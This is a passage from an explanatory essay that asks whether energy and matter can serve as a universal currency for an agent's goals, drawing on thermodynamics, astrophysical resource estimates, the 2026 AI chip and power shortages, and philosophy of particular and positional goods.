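Each flip from down to up takes one unit of angular momentum, written ħ. The average total, including the spin in the memory at the start, is about 0.6 ħ with this reservoir and about 2 ħ if four in ten of the reservoir's spins point up. Erasure therefore takes more angular momentum when the reservoir is more evenly mixed, just as it takes more energy with a warmer bath when the agent uses energy instead.

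In practice, stray magnetic fields would give the two directions slightly different energies, so the erasure would take some energy. Vaccaro and Barnett argue that the amount could still be far below Landauer's limit if the agent finishes before the spins exchange much energy with their surroundings. *Beyond Landauer erasure* (2013) concludes more generally that erasure uses whatever quantity distinguishes a 0 from a 1.

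A store of ordered spin can run out like any other reservoir. Croucher and Vaccaro (2021), in *Memory erasure with finite-sized spin reservoir*, calculated that a finite reservoir erases less information than an infinite one and performs worse with reuse.

Spin can also be used to obtain work. Maxwell's demon could turn heat from a single bath into work, then use a spin reservoir to clear its memory. Total entropy would still rise, because the spin reservoir would become more disordered.

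### Exchange rates between resources

Guryanova, Popescu and colleagues (2015), in *Thermodynamics of quantum systems with multiple conserved quantities*, extended this to any number of conserved quantities. Their bath has a separate inverse temperature β for each one. For energy and spin, the amounts W that an agent can extract from the bath alone must satisfy

β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ ≤ 0

where a negative W is an amount the agent puts in. Suppose that in suitable units β₁ is 2 for energy and β₂ is 1 for spin. The agent can then take out one unit of energy if it puts in at least two units of spin. There is no limit on the energy it can extract, as long as it has enough spin to pay for it.

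Guryanova and colleagues see no reason to give energy a special place in this equation. They replace free energy with a quantity they call free entropy, in which every conserved quantity has the same role. This fits the case for negentropy as the unit of account.

In *The first law of general quantum resource theories* (2018), Sparaciari, del Rio and colleagues looked for exchange rates in resource theories of any kind. A bank, in their terms, is a system that lets an agent swap one resource for another, and so use more of one to save the other. A heat bath is a bank that exchanges energy for information at kT ln 2 per bit. But banks exist only under certain conditions, including that the theory has no free states, so two resources are not guaranteed to have an exchange rate.

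### What the theorem assumes

The many-copy theorem assumes that the agent has a heat bath. It also assumes unlimited time, because conversions at these rates, like any reversible process, would have to be extremely slow.

Brandão and colleagues give the agent complete control over how its systems interact, so that any limits they find are fundamental. They add that their main result does not require controlling every microscopic detail. For a single system without superpositions, an agent can reach the limits just by changing the system's energy levels and putting parts of the system in contact with the bath.

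Other conversions need much more control. In *Complexity-constrained quantum thermodynamics*, Munson, Kothakonda and colleagues (2024) consider a quantum memory that a long, known sequence of operations has scrambled. Its state is completely definite, so its entropy is zero, and an agent that can reverse the whole sequence can reset it without doing any work. To an agent that can perform only a few operations, the memory is almost indistinguishable from a random one, so the agent may have to erase each quantum bit separately. For 1,000 quantum bits, this takes 1,000 kT ln 2 of work.

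The free energy needed to produce a state in practice therefore depends on the agent's abilities and knowledge as well as on the bath. *Landauer vs. Nernst* (2021), a study of the resources needed for cooling, counts the complexity of control as a resource alongside energy and time. *Approaching Resource-Theoretic Optimal Performance with Structured Environments* (2026) describes stricter conversion rules for processes in which the bath keeps no memory of its earlier contact with the system.

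### A price is not a reason to want something

Even where the theorem holds perfectly, it covers only what an agent can make, not whether anyone wants it. An equilibrium state is assigned zero value because it is always available. But someone may want a glass of water at room temperature, the one temperature at which its heat can do no work in that room.

States with equal free energy can also differ in value. A left-handed glove and its mirror image have the same free energy, so the exchange rate between large numbers of them is one for one. But a person who has lost a left glove gains nothing from a warehouse of right-handed ones unless someone can carry out the conversion.

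## What does it take to turn energy into matter, and matter into machines?

Matter and energy are related by E = mc², so a kilogram of anything is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as a one-gigawatt power station delivers in three years. But no known machine can freely convert matter to energy, or energy to matter, at this rate, so the equivalence alone doesn't justify Bostrom's wording, which counts matter as a form of free energy.

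A conservation law restricts how energy and matter can be converted into each other. Protons and neutrons make up nearly all the mass of ordinary matter. Physicists count each of them as +1 and each antiproton or antineutron as −1, and the total, called the baryon number, has stayed the same in every process they have observed. Hydrogen can therefore turn into other elements, but its protons can't simply turn into light, and a machine can't make protons out of light without also making an equal number of antiprotons or antineutrons.

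### From matter to energy

Most ways of getting energy out of matter release only a small part of its mass:

| Process | Share of mass released as energy |
|---|---|
| Burning carbon in oxygen | 0.00000001% |
| A Sun-like star shining over its whole life | 0.07% |
| Splitting uranium-235 | 0.09% |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% |
| Dropping matter onto a black hole that doesn't rotate | 6% |
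| Dropping matter onto a black hole that rotates as fast as possible | 42% |
| Bringing matter and antimatter together | 100% |

Fusion leaves the number of protons and neutrons unchanged but binds them more tightly, which releases energy. Four hydrogen atoms have a mass of 4.0313 atomic mass units and one helium atom has 4.0026, so 0.7% of the mass leaves as energy. Fusing the helium further into iron raises the total to 0.9%. Building heavier elements out of iron takes energy.

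The figure for a star comes from Sandberg and colleagues. It is a tenth of the fusion yield because a star like the Sun fuses only the hydrogen in its core, and most of the rest never gets hot enough to fuse.

Black holes do better because gas that spirals towards one forms a disc, and friction in the disc turns the energy of the fall into heat and light. If the hole doesn't rotate, the gas radiates 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7%, of its mass before it reaches the innermost stable orbit and plunges in. Around a hole with the maximum possible spin, gas can orbit much closer in and radiate 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. The practical maximum is probably nearer 30%, because some of the disc's light falls into the hole and slows its spin.

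An agent that could feed a star to an ideal black hole would get about 600 times as much energy from it as one that can only collect its light.

But that conversion is very hard to undo. An agent can recover some of the energy that fell into the hole by slowing its rotation. Physicists also expect black holes to eventually radiate away all their mass, which would be an exception to the conservation of baryon number. A hole as heavy as the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to do this. Sandberg and colleagues treat matter that collapses into black holes as permanently lost for building things, even though an agent could still use its energy. They estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars is lost this way.

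A civilisation that wanted to keep this matter could stop the heaviest stars from forming. Sandberg and colleagues suggest adding dust to the gas clouds, about one part in 100,000 by mass, so that they cool quickly and break up into smaller stars. An agent that wanted only energy would have less reason to do this.

### From energy to matter

Physicists can turn energy into matter in the laboratory. If a photon with enough energy passes close to an atomic nucleus, it can become an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. The nucleus absorbs the leftover momentum. Making a proton takes about 1,800 times as much energy and usually involves a collision between fast particles. The proton comes with an antiproton, so half the new mass is antimatter.

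Real collisions need more energy than the new particles contain. When an accelerator fires protons at stationary protons, much of the energy has to remain as motion after the collision, so the beam must supply at least three times the energy equivalent of the new proton-antiproton pair.

Suppose an agent had perfect machinery that avoided this waste, and could use the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Earth's mass is equivalent to 5.4 × 10⁴¹ joules, which the Sun takes about 45 million years to produce. Because half the product would be antimatter, the agent would need about 90 million years to make one Earth mass of ordinary matter.

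The agent would also have an Earth mass of antimatter, which is an excellent fuel, but burning it uses up an equal mass of ordinary matter. If the agent burns the antimatter with the matter it has just made, it is left with its original energy and no new planet. If it burns the antimatter with hydrogen from elsewhere, it has in effect exchanged that hydrogen for another kind of matter. It could have made the same exchange by fusing the hydrogen, which would also have released energy.

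An agent therefore needs much more energy to make matter than it gets back by using that matter as fuel. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, about 280 times the 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules released by fusing it into helium. In Krämer and del Rio's theory of currencies, a currency is tight for a resource if buying the resource takes as much of the currency as selling it returns. Energy is far from tight for hydrogen, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

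Collecting matter takes much less energy than creating it. The Sun contains about 333,000 Earth masses, and lifting one Earth mass off its surface would take at least 94 years of the Sun's output, compared with 90 million years to create that much matter from energy. An agent would have reason to create matter only after it ran out of matter to collect. The rule that creating matter also creates an equal amount of antimatter may not be absolute. Ordinary matter far outnumbers antimatter in the universe today, which suggests that some early process broke the rule, but physicists have not identified it.

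### What a supercluster contains

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the mass available in a supercluster of galaxies about 330 million light years across:

| Type of matter | Mass in kilograms | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 2.81 × 10⁴⁷ | 85% |
| Gas between galaxies | 4.66 × 10⁴⁶ | 14% |
| Stars and their remnants | 2.74 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.8% |
| Gas between stars | 8.70 × 10⁴⁴ | 0.3% |
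| Black holes | 8.25 × 10⁴³ | 0.02% |
| Planets and other condensed matter | 3.92 × 10⁴² | 0.001% |

Planets, asteroids and other condensed matter make up about one part in 100,000 of the total, and they are the only part that people already know how to use for energy, computing and storage. An agent that could also take stars apart would have about 700 times as much. Adding the gas would multiply that by about another 18.

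No one knows what dark matter is made of. It has mass, but it doesn't seem to form atoms or give off light. Sandberg and colleagues say it might serve as an energy source if its particles can annihilate one another, but not as a material for storing or processing information. They leave out dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe, because it seems unusable in principle.

Even the ordinary matter would supply much less energy than the equivalent of its mass. If an agent collected all of it and fused the hydrogen, which makes up about three-quarters of it, fusion would release the equivalent of about 0.08% of the supercluster's mass. "A supercluster's worth of resources" could therefore mean amounts that differ by a factor of many thousands, depending on what the agent can do.

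The mix of elements matters as well. Nearly all the gas is hydrogen and helium, which make poor building materials. Stars slowly add heavier elements as they burn. Sandberg and colleagues cite a forecast that after about a trillion years, elements heavier than helium will make up about 20% of ordinary matter, up from one or two percent now.

### Is scattered matter lost for good?

The gas between galaxies is also extremely thin. At one atom per cubic metre, a kilogram of hydrogen would fill a cube more than 800,000 kilometres on each side. Economists have argued about whether an industrial society can recover the materials it scatters, a smaller version of the same problem.

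Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-American economist who brought the second law of thermodynamics into economics, argued that matter runs down much as energy does. Tyres leave rubber on the road and coins lose metal as they pass from hand to hand, and no real process could recover all of it. Sunlight can replace the energy a society uses, but in his view nothing replaces the lost matter. He proposed this as a fourth law of thermodynamics.

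In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, Ayres (1999) argued that the second law of thermodynamics allows a society to recycle everything indefinitely if it has an outside source of exergy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material.

The physics of mixing supports Ayres on the question of principle. Extracting a rare substance from a mixture takes at least

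kT ln(1/x)

per atom, where x is its share of the atoms and molecules in the mixture. This work grows slowly as the substance gets rarer. Diluting it tenfold adds only kT ln 10 per atom, and the total needed to separate everything is always finite.

In practice, though, Georgescu-Roegen's pessimism is easier to understand. Seawater holds roughly a gram of gold in every 100 million tonnes. The formula gives a minimum of about 400 joules to extract that gram, less than it takes to lift a one-kilogram stone 50 metres. But unless the agent can find the gold atoms without moving the water, it has to handle all 100 million tonnes. Pumping that much water up by one metre takes about 10¹² joules, over two billion times the minimum. If the gold were ten times more dilute, the theoretical minimum would barely rise, but the agent would have to handle ten times as much water.

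A simple model shows why recycling needs a stockpile. Suppose an industry wears out 100 tonnes of copper a year and throws it onto a heap, and its recycling plants recover 1% of the heap each year. The heap grows until it holds 10,000 tonnes, at which point the plants recover 100 tonnes a year and replace everything that wears out. They don't have to recover all the copper at once, because whatever they miss stays in the heap and can be recovered later. The industry therefore needs 10,000 tonnes of idle copper, as well as energy to run the plants.

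Romeiro and Sá Earp (2012), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, are closer to Georgescu-Roegen's position. They argue that every round of production and recycling must leave some matter and energy behind in the environment, because otherwise the economy would be a perpetual motion machine. This argument is weak where the economy has an outside energy supply, because a recycling plant that runs on sunlight and gives off heat into space isn't a perpetual motion machine, even if it recovers every atom.

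They are still right, though, that scattered matter damages ecosystems and that the services those ecosystems provide are limited. The heap in the copper example may poison a river. This matters to the people who live by the river, even if an agent that cares only about copper can ignore it.

The model also assumes that nothing leaves the system, but on Earth, helium that gets into the air eventually escapes into space. On the largest scale, Sandberg and colleagues consider starlight, neutrinos and stars that have escaped their galaxies too spread out to be useful.

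### When extra energy doesn't help

Two inputs are complements if each is more useful together with the other, like left and right shoes. In the extreme case, a process needs them in fixed proportions. Suppose a machine takes one gigajoule of energy and two grams of gold to build. With E gigajoules and G grams, an agent can build

min(E, G/2)

machines, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If it has 1,000 gigajoules and 100 grams of gold, it can build 50 machines and has 950 gigajoules left over. Doubling its energy would not let it build even one more. The agent that divided its energy between computing and construction was in a different position, since it always gained something from another unit.

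The surplus energy becomes useful again if the agent can spend it on getting gold. How useful depends on the price:

| Source of the gold | Energy per gram | Extra machines from 950 gigajoules |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater, at the theoretical minimum | 400 joules | 949 |
| Iron, turned into gold at the theoretical minimum | 90 gigajoules | 5 |
| Seawater, counting only the work of pumping it up one metre | 980 gigajoules | 0 |
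| Pure energy, which also makes a gram of antimatter | 180,000 gigajoules | 0 |

So an agent with enough energy could, in principle, always get gold. But the energy required varies by a factor of hundreds of billions between the first row and the last, and only the agent's technology determines which row applies. Nobody knows how to turn iron into gold using anywhere near the theoretical minimum energy, though that minimum looks lower than the energy needed to pump seawater.

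Sandberg and colleagues give a much larger example in a footnote about winds that blow gas out of galaxies. A civilisation could try to keep the gas in by wrapping a galaxy the size of the Milky Way in a balloon of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns. Since carbon makes up only about 0.46% of the available matter, the civilisation would have to mine about 400 million Suns' worth of stars or gas, or make the carbon by fusing several million Suns' worth of lighter elements. The balloon would save only about ten times its weight in gas, so they think it probably wouldn't be worth building.

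### What mature technology has to do

Bostrom claims that basic resources could serve almost any goal "with mature technology". Without such technology, an agent with a supercluster's worth of hydrogen might be unable to build a bicycle. The prices in the gold example show how much this condition matters.

Bostrom warns that gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for agents that can't easily acquire them or can't convert them. He treats better technology, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs the agent values, as a separate convergent instrumental goal. He also considers what it takes to develop a technology, learn to use it, and integrate it with existing technology.

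An agent with poor technology therefore has a choice between gathering more resources and learning to use the ones it has. For a person in the Stone Age, learning to smelt copper would have been more useful than a second mountain of ore. The idea of a universal currency fits best once an agent has finished learning to use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilisations they discuss have reached this point, reasoning that a million years of development should be enough.

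Machines that build copies of themselves could greatly shorten the process. If one factory and all its descendants each build one copy a year, there will be about a million factories after 20 years. But suppose each copy needs one part that the factories can't make, and only ten of these parts arrive from outside each year. After 20 years there can be at most 201 factories, however much energy and metal they have. To keep doubling, the factories must make every part they need, as well as the tools for making those parts.

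OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar goal in a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He said people give too little attention to robots that build other robots, data centres that build other data centres and chips that design their own successors. As of 2026, AI systems depend on supply chains that human companies run across many countries.

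### Compute and energy as the currency of the future

Several technology executives have revived the idea of a physical currency. In March 2024, Sam Altman said that "compute is going to be the currency of the future" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Demand for phone chips is limited, he argued, because most people need only one phone. But if computing gets cheap enough, he expects people to have AI read their email all day as well as work on curing cancer.

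This is a version of the acceptance claim, that there is almost always another use for more. In the same answer, Altman listed energy as the hardest part of supplying computing, followed by data centres, supply chains and chip factories. He did not say that computing is easy to get in exchange for other things.

When Cowen asked in October 2025 why the world doesn't just make more AI chips, Altman replied, "Because we need to make more electrons," meaning electricity. He gave the same answer when asked what one thing he would want more of to have more computing. He expected natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term, and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long term.

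Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in a podcast interview excerpted in Gigafact's *Elon Musk* that "energy is the true currency" because no government can pass a law and suddenly have a lot of it. That makes energy like good money in one respect, but it doesn't show that energy can buy everything else. Musk later told The Economist that ordinary money would be irrelevant by 2036 because AI and robots would produce more goods and services than people could consume (Fortune, 2026).

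At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, tied economic growth to "tokens per dollar per watt", according to Technology Record's *AI diffusion and infrastructure high on the agenda at Davos* (2026). (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.) This ratio describes the exchange of energy for AI output better than a single resource does, because the amount of output per watt depends on where the power is used and what equipment it runs. Nadella also warned that electricity grids would be a constraint.

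### Power without chips, and chips without power

We can test these claims by comparing China and the United States, because in 2026 each has more of a resource the other is short of. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has now. If energy were enough to get computing power, China should have the largest AI data centres.

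*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a data center in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. They estimated the site's power by counting and measuring rooftop cooling units in satellite images, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Blurred, coloured traces of moving fans helped show which buildings were running.

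They estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Horinger's size is clearly not limited by a lack of electricity. The site has about 170 megawatts of computing equipment in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and China generated enough electricity in 2025 to run the equipment at about 7,000 such sites. Horinger's chips perform at most about 0.9 trillion eight-bit operations per joule, compared with 4.5 trillion for Nvidia's B200, although Horinger's figure includes the power that the rest of its servers use.

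China lacks chips. US export controls restrict its access to the best foreign chips and to the machines for making them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds its supply, as reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

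The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In its study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Surplus electricity doesn't relieve this shortage, just as surplus energy didn't help the agent that had run out of gold.

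Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. An AI model first reads a prompt and then writes its answer, and reading depends less on fast memory than writing does. Huawei designed one version of its newest chip for reading, apparently with slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and is saving the scarce memory for other chips. Epoch AI expects the slower version to make up half of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei produces in 2026. So the proportions of resources a process needs aren't always fixed, but changing them takes engineering skill, another resource that isn't on Omohundro's list.

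The United States has the opposite problem. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reported an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year while the grid grows 2%. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens America's lead in AI, and large technology companies are turning to their own gas plants.

Yet the United States has plenty of free energy in the physicist's sense. Sunlight reaches the Earth at nearly 50,000 times the rate at which the world generates electricity. The country lacks enough equipment to collect energy and deliver it to the chips. Yew and Wen report that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build, and that waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years. The United States doesn't make enough transformers for its own power plants and grid,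 and imports some from China.

The shortage of "electrons" that Altman describes is therefore partly a shortage of machines. One country has spare electricity and the other makes better chips, so trade could relieve both countries' shortages, but export controls limit that trade. Even with mature technology, an agent might face a similar barrier if others controlled something it needed and refused to sell it.

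The bottleneck can also change. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2028 as its factories expand, leaving the weaker performance of Huawei's processors as the main constraint. A company that stockpiles memory today could have the wrong component in a few years. An agent that wants more computing power in 2026 has much more reason to seek memory chips, if it is in China, or transformers, if it is in the United States, than to seek raw energy or sand.

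## Which goals need a particular thing or arrangement?

A Chinese data centre that is short of memory can use any chips of the right type, just as the agent that ran out of gold could have used any gram of it. But someone who has lost a grandmother's ring wants that ring. It is a particular good, meaning a specific thing, arrangement, place or moment that an agent wants and for which an equal quantity of something else is no substitute. Such goals test the sufficiency claim, that an agent with enough free energy and matter needs nothing else. How well the claim holds depends on what makes the thing particular.

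### Arrangements with a known design

The bacterium *E. coli* has a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters, and biologists know the whole sequence. An agent that wants this exact sequence wants a specific arrangement of atoms. But any correct copy will do, and so will any atoms of the right elements.

With the right machinery, free energy and matter are enough to copy the genome, and the copy takes very little energy. Each letter is one of four, so it holds two bits, and preparing blank memory for the whole sequence takes at least 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules at room temperature. At 100 kT per letter, the upper end of what DNA-copying enzymes use, copying the genome takes about 2 × 10⁻¹² joules. Correcting errors takes more energy. If the enzymes got one letter in 100,000 wrong, each copy would contain about 46 mistakes. Other enzymes in bacteria check and repair the copy, which brings the error rate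 below one in a billion, so fewer than one copy in 200 contains a mistake.

Sometimes an agent knows what a sequence should do but not what it is. Suppose only one sequence of 20 letters sticks to a certain protein, and the agent can test for this. There are 4²⁰ candidates, or about 10¹². If making and testing each one takes a joule, trying them all takes as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station delivers in 18 minutes. For a sequence of 30 letters, the same power station would need 36 years. More energy still lets the agent search longer sequences, but each added letter multiplies the energy needed by four, so a better search method soon becomes more useful than another power station.

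### A burnt manuscript

Suppose a poet burns the only copy of a 1,000-letter poem and dies before anyone has read it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. That leaves about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible poems. Preparing 1,000 blank bits to store the right one would take at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at room temperature. The agent can easily supply that energy, but it doesn't know which poem to store.

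The agent could not write out every candidate poem. Gurses estimates that everything inside one observer's horizon can absorb only enough entropy for about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations. Even if the agent could write them all out, it would have no way to identify the right one. It could search for a DNA sequence because it had a test for the right answer.

Negentropy determines how much memory an agent can erase, but an agent trying to recover a poem's missing words also needs evidence correlated with what the poet wrote. No calculation on a piece of evidence can increase the information it carries about something else (a theorem called the data processing inequality). Suppose one missing word is equally likely to be any of eight, so the agent lacks three bits. A scorched scrap with the word's first letter might rule out four of the eight, which supplies one bit. Without the scrap, even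 a computer the size of a galaxy would have only a one-in-eight chance of guessing the word.

Physicists generally believe that the basic laws of nature conserve information. If so, burning two different poems would leave slightly different ash, smoke and light, and an agent that captured all of it could in principle run the fire backwards. In practice, some of the record leaves as infrared light, and no agent can catch up with any that escapes into space. The smoke mixes with the air, and each collision spreads the record over more molecules. As with the scrambled quantum memory that Munson and colleagues studied, an agent that can't reverse the whole process gains nothing from its being reversible in principle.

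Resources help when a usable trace survives. In AD 79 the eruption of Vesuvius turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum to charcoal. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages inside unopened scrolls. The ink was still there, so better scanning and more computation could reveal it.

An agent that only wants a poem as moving as the lost one has an easier task, because readers can judge the candidates.

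### Originals valued for their history

For some goals, even a perfect copy is not enough. Elliot, in *Faking Nature*, an essay from 1982, considers a company that wants to mine beach sand for rutile, a titanium ore. Mining will destroy the dunes, but the company promises to rebuild them afterwards exactly as they were. Elliot calls the claim that this would bring back their full value the restoration thesis. He rejects it even for a restoration so good that nobody could detect it. (He adds in a note that a full restoration of these dunes is impossible, because the company will keep the minerals.)

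His reason is that people value wild places partly for their origin. A rebuilt dune lacks the natural dune's unbroken history, which human activity did not shape. Elliot rejects the claim that two things alike in every detail must be equally valuable, because it assumes the point in dispute, that only a thing's present features can matter. He imagines a council that needs to lay sewage pipes where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden, and offers him an indistinguishable replica. He would not accept it as full compensation. He also imagines that he would no longer value a treasured carving in the same way after learning that its maker used the bone of someone killed for the purpose, even though the carving had not changed.

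On this view, a loss can be real even if nobody notices it. Elliot says that if someone secretly swaps his Vermeer for a perfect replica, he has lost something of value, however much he enjoys the replica. An agent with advanced technology could therefore leave people perfectly satisfied without giving them what they wanted. If any atom is as good as another of its kind, as Schrödinger said, the replica could match the original in every physical respect, but it would still have a different history, which no work on the replica could change.

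The comparison with art has weaknesses. Unlike a finished painting, a forest keeps changing as new trees replace old ones. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the forgery analogy and distinguishes companies that promise restoration to win permission for damage from people who repair damage that has already happened. Elliot accepts part of this. He thinks making a polluted river fit for fish again is worthwhile and that other values can outweigh naturalness.

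In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) goes further than Elliot and defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something *more* valuable could replace them. He argues that a person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. A person can also value something because of its special relation to them, as with the grandmother's ring.

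Cohen's bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that includes the essay, states the condition for replacing x with y as

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y stand for the value in each thing, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets because it already exists. If x is 10 and Δ(x) is 3, a replacement worth 12 is not good enough, but one worth 14 is.

Bader doubts that this can be made consistent. Suppose someone wrongly replaces x with the thing worth 12. That thing now exists, so it counts as 15, and correcting the mistake by replacing it with the one worth 14 is no longer justified. Bader also asks whether bad things that already exist should count as extra bad. If so, something worth −10 counts as −13, and replacing it with something worth −12 looks like an improvement. The new thing then counts as −15, so replacing it with something worth −14 also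 looks like an improvement, and each replacement makes things worse. Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people should respect.

The choice between these accounts affects whether an agent gathering resources could justify destroying an original. A large enough gain can justify it if being the original adds a fixed amount of value, but there may be no large enough gain if being the original gives the thing a status.

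In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) bases the bias on psychology instead. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking the attachment is painful. This explains why someone would keep a battered old mug, but it seems to give no reason to protect a wilderness that nobody knows about.

### Rank and other people's choices

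The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for goods that economic growth cannot make plentiful. His definition, which his son Donald Hirsch quotes in *Note Biografiche*, covers anything "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and anything that crowding makes worse. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (Lee, 2016) gives holiday homes in the Hamptons and places at Harvard as examples. Hirsch argues in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book, that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership.

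Rank shows this most clearly. If three people have 10, 20 and 40 units of wealth, doubling gives them 20, 40 and 80, and the order stays the same. Competition for a single post works similarly. Suppose there are two candidates, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending:

| First candidate spends | Second candidate spends | First candidate's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 30% |
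| 60 | 70 | 46% |
| 60 | 140 | 30% |

The first candidate gains by doubling their spending, but only until the second does the same. So the acceptance claim holds for each candidate separately, although giving both more resources helps neither. An agent that wants to be first may want resources even more than one that wants paperclips, because the amount it needs depends on what its rivals have. It could also get ahead by reducing its rivals' resources.

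Other goals depend on what people freely choose. An agent can pay someone to apologize, but the payment makes the apology harder to believe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, but museums keep some, and some private owners are too attached to theirs to sell. A sufficiently powerful collector who only wanted the coins could take the rest by force, but force would defeat the goal of having the owners part with them willingly.

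### How common are such goals?

There is no agreed way to count possible goals, so "almost any goal" has no exact meaning. Human goals are easier to assess, and most involve both particular things and interchangeable ones. A parent wants a particular child to be healthy, but one dose of the right medicine is as good as another. Resources can therefore serve nearly all human goals at least a little, even though many also involve a person, place or object that resources could not replace.

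Public decisions sometimes depend on whether a goal needs a particular thing. Elliot cites an official inquiry into sand mining on Australia's Fraser Island, which concluded that even successful replanting would be irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area. On some environmentalist views, any settlement of other star systems would be a catastrophe, and it would be better to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve, a goal that an agent could not serve by processing more matter.

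Hirsch expected positional goods to become more important as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs. Forethought similarly argues that people with very different values now agree on the importance of health and wealth because both help with so many other things. As people get enough of these, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they may agree much less about that. Forethought adds that extremely rich people might still compete, for instance to have more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival.

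Lee thinks Hirsch was too pessimistic. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper, agrees that average status cannot rise, but shows that price changes could discourage people from pursuing status, so they won't necessarily pursue it more as their society grows richer. Some goods are also only partly positional. Donald Hirsch points out that a degree can help one person get ahead of others, but a better-educated workforce can also make everyone more productive.

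### Is a very good future a narrow target?

A very good future might also require a very specific arrangement. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. A future falls short of this if an even chance of that best future or extinction would be better than having it for certain. Moral views are "easygoing" if they count a wide range of futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if they count only a narrow range.

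The easygoing view fits common sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future in which a hundred billion people live happily at any one time, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, without war or environmental destruction. An advanced society with plenty of energy and matter might well achieve this. It seems strange to prefer a coin flip between something even better and extinction.

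MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think the target is probably narrow, partly because a single flaw, such as mistreating vast numbers of digital minds, could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They suggest treating a future's value as the product of several scores. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03, while a future at the threshold of the top 0.1% is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at that threshold. Abundant resources might raise one score to its maximum without improving the others.

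Another reason applies on views where value rises in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of what was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, so to come close to what is possible, a society would have to use its resources in almost exactly the best way.

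Views that put an upper limit on value can be just as fussy. Suppose a view counts good and bad things separately, and one star system's worth of either is enough to reach more than half its limit. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars devotes one star system's worth of resources, or one part in 10²², to bad things, they cancel more than half of the value it could have achieved.

The fussy views face objections too. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the happy society of a hundred billion. Many people would find that absurd. A view becomes easygoing if it subtracts bad things from good ones before applying a low limit to the result. But then adding one happy star system to a universe where vast amounts of good and bad exactly balance could turn a future no better than extinction into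 a mostly great one, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find implausible.

Their method also leaves out some views that they do not consider unreasonable. It assumes that any two futures can be compared, and that a good enough chance of a better outcome can make up for any risk. Someone who thinks no gain could justify destroying a wilderness would reject the second assumption.

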